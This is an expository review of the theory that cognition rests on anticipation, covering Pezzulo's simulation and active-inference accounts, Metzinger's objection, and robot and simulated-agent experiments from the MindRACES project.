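If people imagine an action with the same mechanisms that perform it, imagining should take about as long as acting. Jean Decety and colleagues found that it does for some movements. But people can plan the walk home in much less time than the walk takes. To explain this, Pezzulo suggests that simulations vary in depth with the task, from abstract schemas down to muscle activation. This is plausible, but it weakens the timing evidence, because the theory can now fit both equal and unequal times by varying the level of detail. The theory needs to specify in advance which tasks require detailed simulation and which require abstract simulation.

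Interference between imagining and moving is stronger evidence. Wohlschläger (2001) found that mentally rotating an object affected the rotating movements people made with their hands. Spivey and colleagues (2004) found that participants who imagined people on different floors of a building tended to move their eyes up or down accordingly, although there was nothing to look at. These results show that imagining engages the systems that control movement, but they don't rule out Mahon and Caramazza's suggestion that this activity is a side effect.

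In 2002, Schwoebel and colleagues described a man with damage to both parietal lobes. When he imagined moving his hand, he couldn't stop himself from actually moving it, and he was unaware that he had. We would expect this if imagining a movement produces real motor commands that the brain normally blocks. But this is only one patient, and the damage may have affected more than the blocking.

### Goals as expectations

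In *An Active Inference view of cognitive control*, Pezzulo (2012) restated the idea using active inference, a theory developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston and colleagues. In this theory, perception and action both reduce prediction error or, more formally, minimise a quantity called free energy. A driver who expects a speed of 120 and sees 112 can revise her expectation (perception) or press the accelerator until the speedometer reads 120 (action). A goal is then an expectation that the agent makes true by acting.

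Pezzulo adds a covert loop to the overt loop that deals with the present situation. The covert loop has to suppress proprioception, the sense of the body's position. Otherwise, an agent imagining a raised arm would predict a raised arm but feel a lowered one, and the arm would move to remove the error. Suppressing this feedback lets the agent use the covert loop to try out sequences of imagined actions. The goal selected this way becomes a prior, or standing expectation, for the overt loop, which has the same effect as holding the goal in working memory. Feedback from acting can then lead the agent to revise the goal. The overt loop can also help with thinking, as when Tetris players rotate a block on the screen to see where it fits.

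In the 2009 model, motivation settles the competition between actions. Pezzulo, Rigoli and Friston (2018), in *Hierarchical Active Inference*, define its role more exactly. One hierarchy in the brain passes goals down from general to specific levels, and a second, motivational hierarchy sets their precision, meaning how much each goal counts. Their example is a diner deciding whether to have dessert. Hunger makes the cake count for more, being on a diet makes it count for less, and her birthday may put the cake first again. Progress also increases precision, because it makes success look more likely. This could explain why people struggle to give up a partly finished task, even when the reward is small.

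Inhibition can also come from comparing whole courses of action, as in an agent simulated by Pezzulo, Rigoli and Friston. For up to 16 rounds, the agent could accept a low offer or wait for a higher one, at the risk of losing the offer. In one run it waited and accepted a high offer in the tenth round, and in another the offer disappeared in the fifth. The agent held back because waiting looked better than accepting. Psychologists often describe inhibition as a race between a process that starts an action and one that stops it, but this agent didn't need a separate stopping process. The patient who acted out what he imagined is harder to explain in this way, since he presumably didn't prefer to move.

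Treating goals as expectations also blurs Castelfranchi's distinction between beliefs, which should change to fit the facts, and goals, which needn't. A dieter who notices that she is eating cake has an expectation that her senses contradict. Something has to make her put down the fork instead of concluding that she isn't on a diet. High precision might do this, but people can also revise beliefs they are very sure of. Pezzulo, Rigoli and Friston list as an open question how their scheme relates to the ordinary distinction between belief and desire.

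### When simulating is worth the cost

Simulation takes time and effort, and an agent that simulated before every step would get little done. Pezzulo, Rigoli and Chersi (2013), in *The Mixed Instrumental Controller*, treat simulating as something an agent chooses to do when the likely benefit exceeds the cost. Their agent is a simulated rat in a maze. For each turn at a junction it has a stored value *Q*, learned from past rewards, and an uncertainty *C* about that value. The value of the information it could get by simulating the first of two turns is

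*VoI*₁ = *C*₁ / (|*Q*₁ − *Q*₂| + *ε*),

where *ε* is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The rat simulates the turn if the result is above a threshold, which was 0.5 in their simulations and stands for the time and effort involved. For example, if the two turns are worth 5 and 1 and the uncertainty is 1, the result is about 0.25, and the rat relies on the stored value. If they are worth 5 and 4, the result is about 1, and it simulates.

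The rat then imagines *N* trips that begin with this turn, making more of them when it is more uncertain, and combines the imagined rewards with the stored value:

new *Q*₁ = (*Q*₁ + *C*₁ × sum of imagined rewards) / (1 + *C*₁ × *N*).

If the stored value is 4, the uncertainty is 1, and three imagined trips each bring a reward of 5, the new value is (4 + 15) / 4 = 4.75. The rat uses this value to choose. After it moves, it learns from the actual outcome, starting from the value it had before the simulation.

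Pezzulo and colleagues tested the model in a maze with two successive left-or-right choices. When one end held a steady reward averaging 5, the rat simulated a lot at first and then stopped. When they moved the reward after 50 trials, the simulations came back and then faded again. With more variable rewards, the rat simulated for longer but still stopped eventually, because one route was clearly better. It kept simulating throughout only when the rewards were variable and the routes were closer in value, with a total of 3 available on the left and 5 on the right.

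Real rats do something similar. They pause at a junction and turn their heads towards one branch and then the other, while place cells in the hippocampus fire as though the animal were running down that branch. These forward sweeps disappear once the rat has learned the route well. The disappearance is hard to explain with an influential earlier model, in which a habit system and a planning system both work on every decision. The 2013 model explains it, but Pezzulo and colleagues already knew about the disappearance when they designed the model. Its stronger tests are predictions they left for others to check, such as that sweeps return when the reward moves and that they depend on how close the alternatives are in value.

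They acknowledge that the formula is a rough approximation. It uses only the difference between the values, so a choice between 1 and 2 gets as much thought as a choice between 1,001 and 1,002. The simulated rat also knew the layout of the maze from the start, so it could misjudge the rewards but not where a turn would lead. A real agent doesn't know how good its model is when it has to decide whether to simulate.

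Pezzulo, Cartoni and colleagues (2016), in *Active Inference, epistemic value, and vicarious trial and error*, do not use a separate calculation of this kind. They value a course of action for the reward it should bring and the uncertainty it should remove, and the balance between habit and deliberation depends on these two values.

### Metzinger's objection

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, in *The Problem of Mental Action* (2017), doubts that active inference can explain thinking at all. According to active inference, a person raises her arm by predicting how the raised arm will feel, and the movement makes the prediction true. Someone adding 2 and 3 in her head doesn't move anything, and she needn't predict any sensory event. The objection has little force for the driver who imagines overtaking, since her simulation predicts what she would see and feel, but it is much stronger for arithmetic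 and logical argument.

In Metzinger's account, mental actions typically aim at knowledge, such as knowing the sum of 2 and 3. He contrasts them with mental behaviour like mind wandering, which has no conscious goal and which people can't stop at will. The ability to stop, which he calls veto control, is central to his notion of mental autonomy. He suggests that a wandering mind produces a stream of possible thoughts, and that a person occasionally pursues one of them. He estimates that people control their thinking for only about a third of their conscious lives.

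Pezzulo (2018), in a commentary on *The Problem of Mental Action*, accepts that mental actions aim at knowledge, but replies that the variables an agent controls can include its own states of knowledge and mental processes. He describes someone checking out of a rented apartment who has to leave the keys inside. She can close the door at once, go through her luggage in her mind, or walk through the rooms again. The mental check is usually faster than the walk but more likely to miss something. An active inference agent can compare all three, because it already weighs reducing uncertainty against making progress on the task.

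This shows how an agent could decide when to think, but gives less detail on how it thinks. The driver can control her speed because she has a reading of it and can predict how the pedal will change it. Similarly, to control her certainty about the luggage, the woman in the apartment needs some measure of that certainty and a prediction of how a mental check would change it. Pezzulo concedes that a comprehensive theory would require models of the agent's own inference and beliefs.

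Motor control may provide a start. A filter needs some estimate of how reliable its predictions are to set *K* well, and the *C* in the maze model is a similar quantity. But predicting how a particular line of thought will change uncertainty takes more than registering it, and reaching for a cup doesn't seem to require that kind of prediction. Metzinger therefore seems to have identified a missing part of the theory, but he hasn't shown that it can't be supplied.

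### Where the goals of thinking come from

Pezzulo distinguishes the covert loop from mind wandering by saying that goals at higher levels of the hierarchy control it. Those goals can ultimately come from bodily drives, such as the need for food, which nobody inside the animal chooses. The theory therefore doesn't need an endless series of higher levels, or an inner chooser, which would be the thinker that the theory is meant to explain.

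Drives are too general to explain most of what people think about, though. Pezzulo, Rigoli and Friston ask how the brain gets from thirst to the goal of having a glass of wine in a favourite canteen, but they leave the question open. *Forward and Backward Inference in Spatial Cognition* (2013) also leaves aside how agents produce their own goals, and the modellers decided where the rewards were in its maze. In all this work, motivation mostly determines which of its existing goals an agent pursues.

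Subgoals are easier to explain than the goals they serve. *The Radically Embodied Conscious Cybernetic Bayesian Brain* (2021) proposes that agents repeatedly compare what they sense with what they imagine, and that the mismatches generate subgoals. For example, someone who wants tea while writing and finds her cup empty might acquire the goal of going to the kitchen, but the process starts from her existing desire for tea.

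More recent proposals begin with goals. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (2025) treats goals as more basic than a central agent and describes how they shape the agent's representations. This removes the inner chooser but doesn't by itself explain why someone acquires one goal and not another. *From the logic of coordination to goal-directed reasoning* (2026) argues that for an artificial system to have goals of its own, the goals must develop through its internal dynamics, and the system must evaluate them itself and revise them when necessary to stay coherent. Engineers would still have to build in the tendency towards coherence. By Castelfranchi's criterion, that tendency could be a pseudo-goal, like fuel saving in a heating system, unless the system also represented coherence as a state to achieve.

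## Robots and simulated agents in the MindRACES project

Researchers can test parts of Castelfranchi and Pezzulo's theory on machines. If forward models help an agent control its movements, an agent without them should do worse at the same task. If running the models off-line makes planning possible, an agent that can do this should avoid dangers that other agents run into. The European Commission's Sixth Framework Programme funded experiments of this kind in MindRACES ("from Reactive to Anticipatory Cognitive Embodied Systems"), which ran from October 2004 to December 2007. The project page at ISTC-CNR in Rome, *MindRACES*, mentions eight partners and more than 80 publications.

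Rino Falcone, who works at the same institute, managed the project. Castelfranchi worked on the theory of goals and expectations, and he and Falcone helped build software agents that respond when their expectations fail. According to CORDIS, the Commission's database of research projects, the project's main claim is that robots and other devices need sophisticated cognitive abilities based on anticipation if they are to act autonomously, cope with changing surroundings and be trustworthy in supporting people.

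According to MindRACES's *Deliverable WP2*, the partners agreed on three shared scenarios: finding an object, predicting in a changing world, and a game of guards and thieves. They also chose a few common measures of success, and each partner could add its own.

After the project ended, Pezzulo, Butz and colleagues (2008) surveyed fourteen of its case studies in *Endowing Artificial Systems with Anticipatory Capabilities*. They reported that anticipation helped in every one. But they were project members writing about their own work, and they chose these studies as "success cases", so the survey can't show how often anticipation makes no difference. It also contains little about trust. In the closest study, people played chess against a robot whose emotional expressions depended on the mismatch between what it predicted and what it sensed. The players found its behaviour believable and understandable.

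### Robot arms

One study supports the claim that controlling movement requires prediction because feedback arrives late. Christian Balkenius and Birger Johansson built a robot arm that caught a plastic toy fish moving in a circle. The system took about half a second to turn a camera image into a movement. At 20 centimetres per second, for example, the fish would move 10 centimetres before the arm responded. The system learned to predict where the fish would be, and Pezzulo and colleagues report that it couldn't have tracked the fish successfully otherwise.

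Martin Butz and Oliver Herbort's SURE REACH, which controls a simulated arm with three joints, is closer to the ideomotor principle. Like the infant with the rattle, it starts with random movements and learns which posture follows each command. It can then work backwards from a desired posture to the commands that lead there. When the researchers put an obstacle in the way or disabled a joint, the system found another way to reach the target.

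Baldassarre (2007), in *Final report on integration*, describes a later version that also learned where to aim. It had to hit a rewarded target next to a penalty area, and it aimed further from the penalty area when the penalty was larger. People had behaved similarly in an earlier psychological experiment.

SURE REACH is fairly good evidence that a machine can have goals in Castelfranchi and Pezzulo's sense. Researchers can give it a new target without retraining it, much as someone can reset a thermostat. But its goals still come from the researchers or their system of rewards.

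### Catching prey with and without forward models

Pezzulo and Calvi (2006), in *A Schema Based Model of the Praying Mantis*, tested on-line prediction by comparing a simulated agent with a version that lacked forward models. The agent had to catch prey and escape from predators among obstacles and other moving objects. It had competing drives, such as hunger and the avoidance of predators, and schemas for actions such as detecting prey, chasing it and fleeing. As in Pezzulo's account of choosing between actions, which schema controlled the body depended on how reliable the schemas' predictions were and which drives were active. In the version without forward models, the schemas only responded to stimuli.

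Pezzulo and Calvi measured how well each agent satisfied its drives. The agent with forward models did better, even though it had to use computing time for predictions while moving. In their survey, Pezzulo and colleagues give no figure for the difference, but they present the result as evidence against Brooks's view that agents in a changing environment should be reactive.

In this agent, however, the forward models both improved the control of each movement and helped determine which schema took over. The comparison agent had neither function, so the advantage might have come from better steering or from better choices between chasing and fleeing. Both are uses of prediction, but according to the 2007 argument, prediction first served the control of movement. A more direct test of that claim would need a third agent that used forward models to steer but chose between schemas in some other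 way.

### Looking for treasure in a guarded house

Pezzulo's second comparison tested two agents in a simulated house, where each had to find a treasure before the guards caught it. Both used forward models while they moved, but only one could also run its schemas off-line. This agent had an extra mechanism that stopped the current action if the simulated outcome was dangerous, and another that compared simulated sequences of actions and activated the best. It was again better at satisfying its drives, but the survey again gives no figures.

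The result could have been different, because the guards keep moving while the agent simulates. Suppose an agent at a junction picks the safe corridor 60% of the time without simulating and 90% of the time after simulating. If the guards have a 20% chance of catching it while it pauses, it gets through 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of the time, so simulating helps. If they have a 40% chance, it gets through only 54% of the time and would do better to run without simulating. With these numbers, simulating helps only if the risk of being caught during the pause is below one third.

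Off-line prediction takes more time than on-line prediction because the agent has to look many steps ahead and compare several alternatives. The treasure-seeking agent still benefited from it, but this result depends on how fast the designers made the guards and the simulations. Pezzulo's later model of a rat in a maze addresses the same trade-off.

The experiment supports the step in the 2007 argument where an agent reuses its movement mechanisms off-line. The schemas that guided the agent through the house also produced its plans, and it didn't need a separate symbolic description of the house. But the agent could use its predictions of danger only because the designers had built in mechanisms for stopping and for comparing plans, and the experiment doesn't explain how an animal would have acquired them.

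In another study, a real robot with a narrow field of view had to find a coloured cup placed at random in a room. It built a model of the room from relatively few real trials and then practised in the model, which was much faster than driving around. According to Pezzulo and colleagues, the robot couldn't have learned the whole task in a reasonable time without its anticipatory components. Simulation saves time here instead of adding to it, because the robot simulates before it has to act and each simulated trial replaces a real one.

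Baldassarre also describes an architecture that combines schemas with a layer of explicit beliefs, goals and plans. For example, the upper layer might adopt the goal of making coffee, and the schemas would carry out the movements. The agent can test some of its beliefs by running schemas in simulation. In complex environments that required both immediate and distant goals, the agent did better than agents with only one of the two layers. *DiPRA* (2009) reports tests of such a two-layer architecture in the guards-and-thieves scenario. The comparison with single-layer agents suggests that planning and sensorimotor control work well together, but it doesn't show that planning developed from sensorimotor control, because the designers supplied both.

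### Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each decide whether to cooperate or defect. They might get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. When the same players meet repeatedly, a player who defects now can also lose the other's cooperation later.

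Emilian Lalev and Maurice Grinberg built players around a recurrent neural network, a type of network that can learn patterns over time. It received the payoffs and previous moves and predicted the opponent's next move. A further mechanism then evaluated future payoffs. The researchers first compared the model with people playing against a computer. People's cooperation depends on a ratio called the cooperation index. If *R* is the reward for mutual cooperation, *P* the payoff for mutual defection, *T* the payoff for defecting alone and *S* the payoff for cooperating alone, the index is

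(*R* − *P*) / (*T* − *S*),

which is (3 − 1) / (5 − 0) = 0.4 in the example above. The model's cooperation depended on the index too, mostly because of its forward-looking settings.

Lalev and Grinberg then simulated five small societies of these players, each more anticipatory than the one before. Cooperation rose from 5% in the least anticipatory society to 30% in the most. Average payoffs also rose, and runs of mutual cooperation grew longer, although they were still fairly short. Pezzulo and colleagues write that people cooperate at rates close to those of the most anticipatory players.

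The simulation increased anticipation in steps, which is more informative than comparing agents with and without it. But more foresight doesn't always lead to more cooperation. If two players know which round is the last, they have no reason to cooperate in it, and perfectly rational players can reason backwards from there to defecting in every round. The simulated players were also trying to maximise their points, not to cooperate, although cooperating was often a good way to do so. In Castelfranchi's terms, cooperation was closer to a pseudo-goal.

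In 2017, Fernández Domingos, Burguillo and colleagues reported a similar finding from outside the project in *Coordinating Human and Agent Behavior in Collective-Risk Scenarios*. In the game they used, one player looks at the reputation of another, the dictator, and decides whether to play. The dictator then decides how much of a sum to share. A dictator who shares little keeps more now but may find fewer partners later. All the simulated players had recurrent networks, but only those that used them to predict future outcomes adapted, as people do, when the researchers changed the game.

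Fernández Domingos and colleagues add that Lalev and Grinberg found the same pattern in 2006. Forward-looking and backward-looking players behaved similarly overall within individual games, but only the forward-looking players adapted when the payoffs changed. Experimenters who measure performance only on a fixed task may therefore miss the effect of anticipation.

### Surprise and caution

Castelfranchi's own agents follow his definitions more closely. They are belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents, programs that keep explicit records of their beliefs, their goals and the actions they are committed to. He and his colleagues added expectations, which he defines as predictions combined with goals.

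The same failed prediction can have different effects. If the forecast rain doesn't come, a farmer with a dry field is disappointed, and someone holding an outdoor wedding is relieved. A tourist who has already left may be surprised but has no reason to be either. *Anticipation and Emotions for Goal Directed Agents* (Lorini, Piunti and colleagues, 2008) focuses on emotions that arise from a mismatch between expectation and event, and describes how they affect learning, attention, belief revision and action. ISTC-CNR's *Why do we feel surprise?* distinguishes surprise at such a mismatch from astonishment, in which an event contradicts long-held beliefs. For example, if the police come to arrest an innocent man, he may stop believing that honest people don't get arrested.

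Castelfranchi, Falcone and Piunti (2006), in *Agents with Anticipatory Behaviors*, modelled some of the short-term functions of surprise and studied how cautious agents fared in risky surroundings. They analysed the results in terms of both the environment and how the agents' caution worked. Both matter because an agent that slows down after every unexpected event may avoid some accidents, but in a safe environment it will mostly waste time.

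In *Surprise as Shortcut for Anticipation*, Piunti, Castelfranchi and Falcone built mental states of this kind into a general architecture and tested it. When the agent detects a disturbing event, it enters a mental state with a ready-made way of choosing actions and allocating resources, so it doesn't have to work out a response from scratch.

Lorini and Piunti used surprise to decide which beliefs an agent should update. Their agent revises its beliefs only when new information conflicts with them and is relevant to its current task. They compared the effort agents put into perceiving and updating beliefs with the tasks they achieved. As the environment changed faster, agents put more effort into keeping their beliefs up to date but didn't achieve enough extra tasks to make up for it. This supports filtering updates this way, although an agent that ignores everything unrelated to its current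 task may miss an unexpected opportunity.

Expectations can also affect when an agent gives up a plan. BDI agents traditionally drop an intention once they achieve the goal or it becomes infeasible. An agent with expectations can reconsider earlier, as someone planning Easter in Capri might on hearing that the ferry crews intend to strike. These agents show how expectations can help an agent manage its goals, but not where goals come from, because the programmers wrote the goals into them.

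### A predator with no explicit goal

A team at the Austrian Research Institute for Artificial Intelligence programmed a Sony AIBO robot dog to catch another robot. *Experimental results and benchmarking of mechanisms based on analogy* (Butz, 2007) describes the dog's control system, which borrows ideas from the immune system. The system contains many small rules called antibodies, each with a condition, an action and an expected result. At each step, the system carries out the action of the antibody that best fits what the sensors detect.

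The system then strengthens or weakens that antibody depending on how well the action served built-in drives such as hunger, greed and exploration, and on how good the antibody's predictions were. Strong antibodies produce slightly altered copies of themselves, and the system deletes weak antibodies.

In simulation, 100 antibodies were enough for the AIBO to catch its prey reliably after about 10 minutes of learning. The AIBO seems to have learned to turn in the direction the prey was moving until the prey left its view, and then to walk forward. Since the prey mostly moved in circles, this brought the AIBO into its path. On the real robot, noise in the camera images made the sensor readings less reliable, and the system needed more antibodies and more time to settle.

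Pezzulo and colleagues state that the goal of catching the prey is only implicit in the strengths of the antibodies. Catching the prey is therefore a pseudo-goal by Castelfranchi's definition, even though the robot receives a reward for it. This is consistent with the theory, since Pezzulo holds that much anticipatory behaviour is not goal-directed. But anyone watching the AIBO cut off its prey would probably say that the robot's goal was to catch it.

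The AIBO may not even need to predict anything once it has learned this strategy, which depends only on what the camera shows now and what it showed a moment ago. The strategy could be a case of implicit anticipation, like that of the migrating birds, although the antibodies' expected results did contribute to the learning.

The project also produced a predator with explicit goals. It learned how likely each action was to lead from one camera view to another. It treated its closest views of the prey so far as desired states and worked backwards from them to choose an action. Both predators succeeded as long as the prey's behaviour didn't change abruptly, so success at this task isn't evidence of an explicit goal.

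Experimenters could tell the two predators apart by making the prey worthless, as in Dickinson's experiments with rats. The predator with explicit goals should change its behaviour as soon as they change its desired views. The immune-system predator would probably keep chasing until new rewards had altered its antibodies. The survey reports no such test.

### Drives supplied by the designers

In all these experiments, designers chose what mattered to the agents, whether it was food, safety, treasure or points. Anticipation helped the agents get these things. Their better performance therefore doesn't show that anticipation gives an agent goals of its own.

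Castelfranchi and Pezzulo could reply that animals don't choose their basic drives either, since natural selection supplies them. Their theory is mainly about how agents come to represent and pursue absent states, and the treasure-seeking agent does construct plans that no designer wrote for it. This answer seems fair for plans and subgoals. But people can also come to value new things, such as money, and none of the agents in the survey did anything comparable.

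The small scale of the tasks is another limitation. Pezzulo and colleagues acknowledge that a predator much faster than its prey can head straight for it. Prediction becomes useful when the two are about equally fast, and more so when there are obstacles to hide behind. They also remark that "it is easy to construct scenarios in which pure reactive behavior rarely succeeds". A single scenario in which prediction works better is therefore weak evidence that robots generally need it. It would be more useful to know how the advantage changes with the speed of the prey, the number of obstacles and the resources prediction requires.

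Better controls would also help. *The Predator's Purpose*, a separate simulation study, includes some prey that take account of which predators are paying attention to them. It also includes a control group of prey that behave in the same way but believe that randomly chosen predators are targeting them. Comparing the two groups tests whether the benefit comes from the knowledge or from the behaviour designed around it. A similar control for the guarded house would be an agent that pauses to simulate but receives scrambled predictions. If it did as well as the original agent, the pauses alone might explain how the original avoided the guards.

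Some independent evidence favours anticipation. Robohub, a robotics news site, describes an experiment by Christian Blum in which a robot had to get safely down a corridor while five others moved at random. A controller that simulated the consequences of the robot's actions did better than a purely reactive one. The experimenters called this a proof of concept. It is stronger evidence that simulation is useful than that simulation arose in any particular way.

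The project itself has received less outside scrutiny. A 2010 notice of Pezzulo and colleagues' book in the journal *Kybernetes* describes its contents without testing its claims, and Fernández Domingos and colleagues remarked in 2017 that anticipation had received little attention in recent years. Some work has continued. *Reflexive anticipatory reasoning by BDI agents* (Hübner, Burattini and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that simulate their own future behaviour as well as their environment. An agent looking several steps ahead needs to do this because later events depend partly on what it decides along the way.
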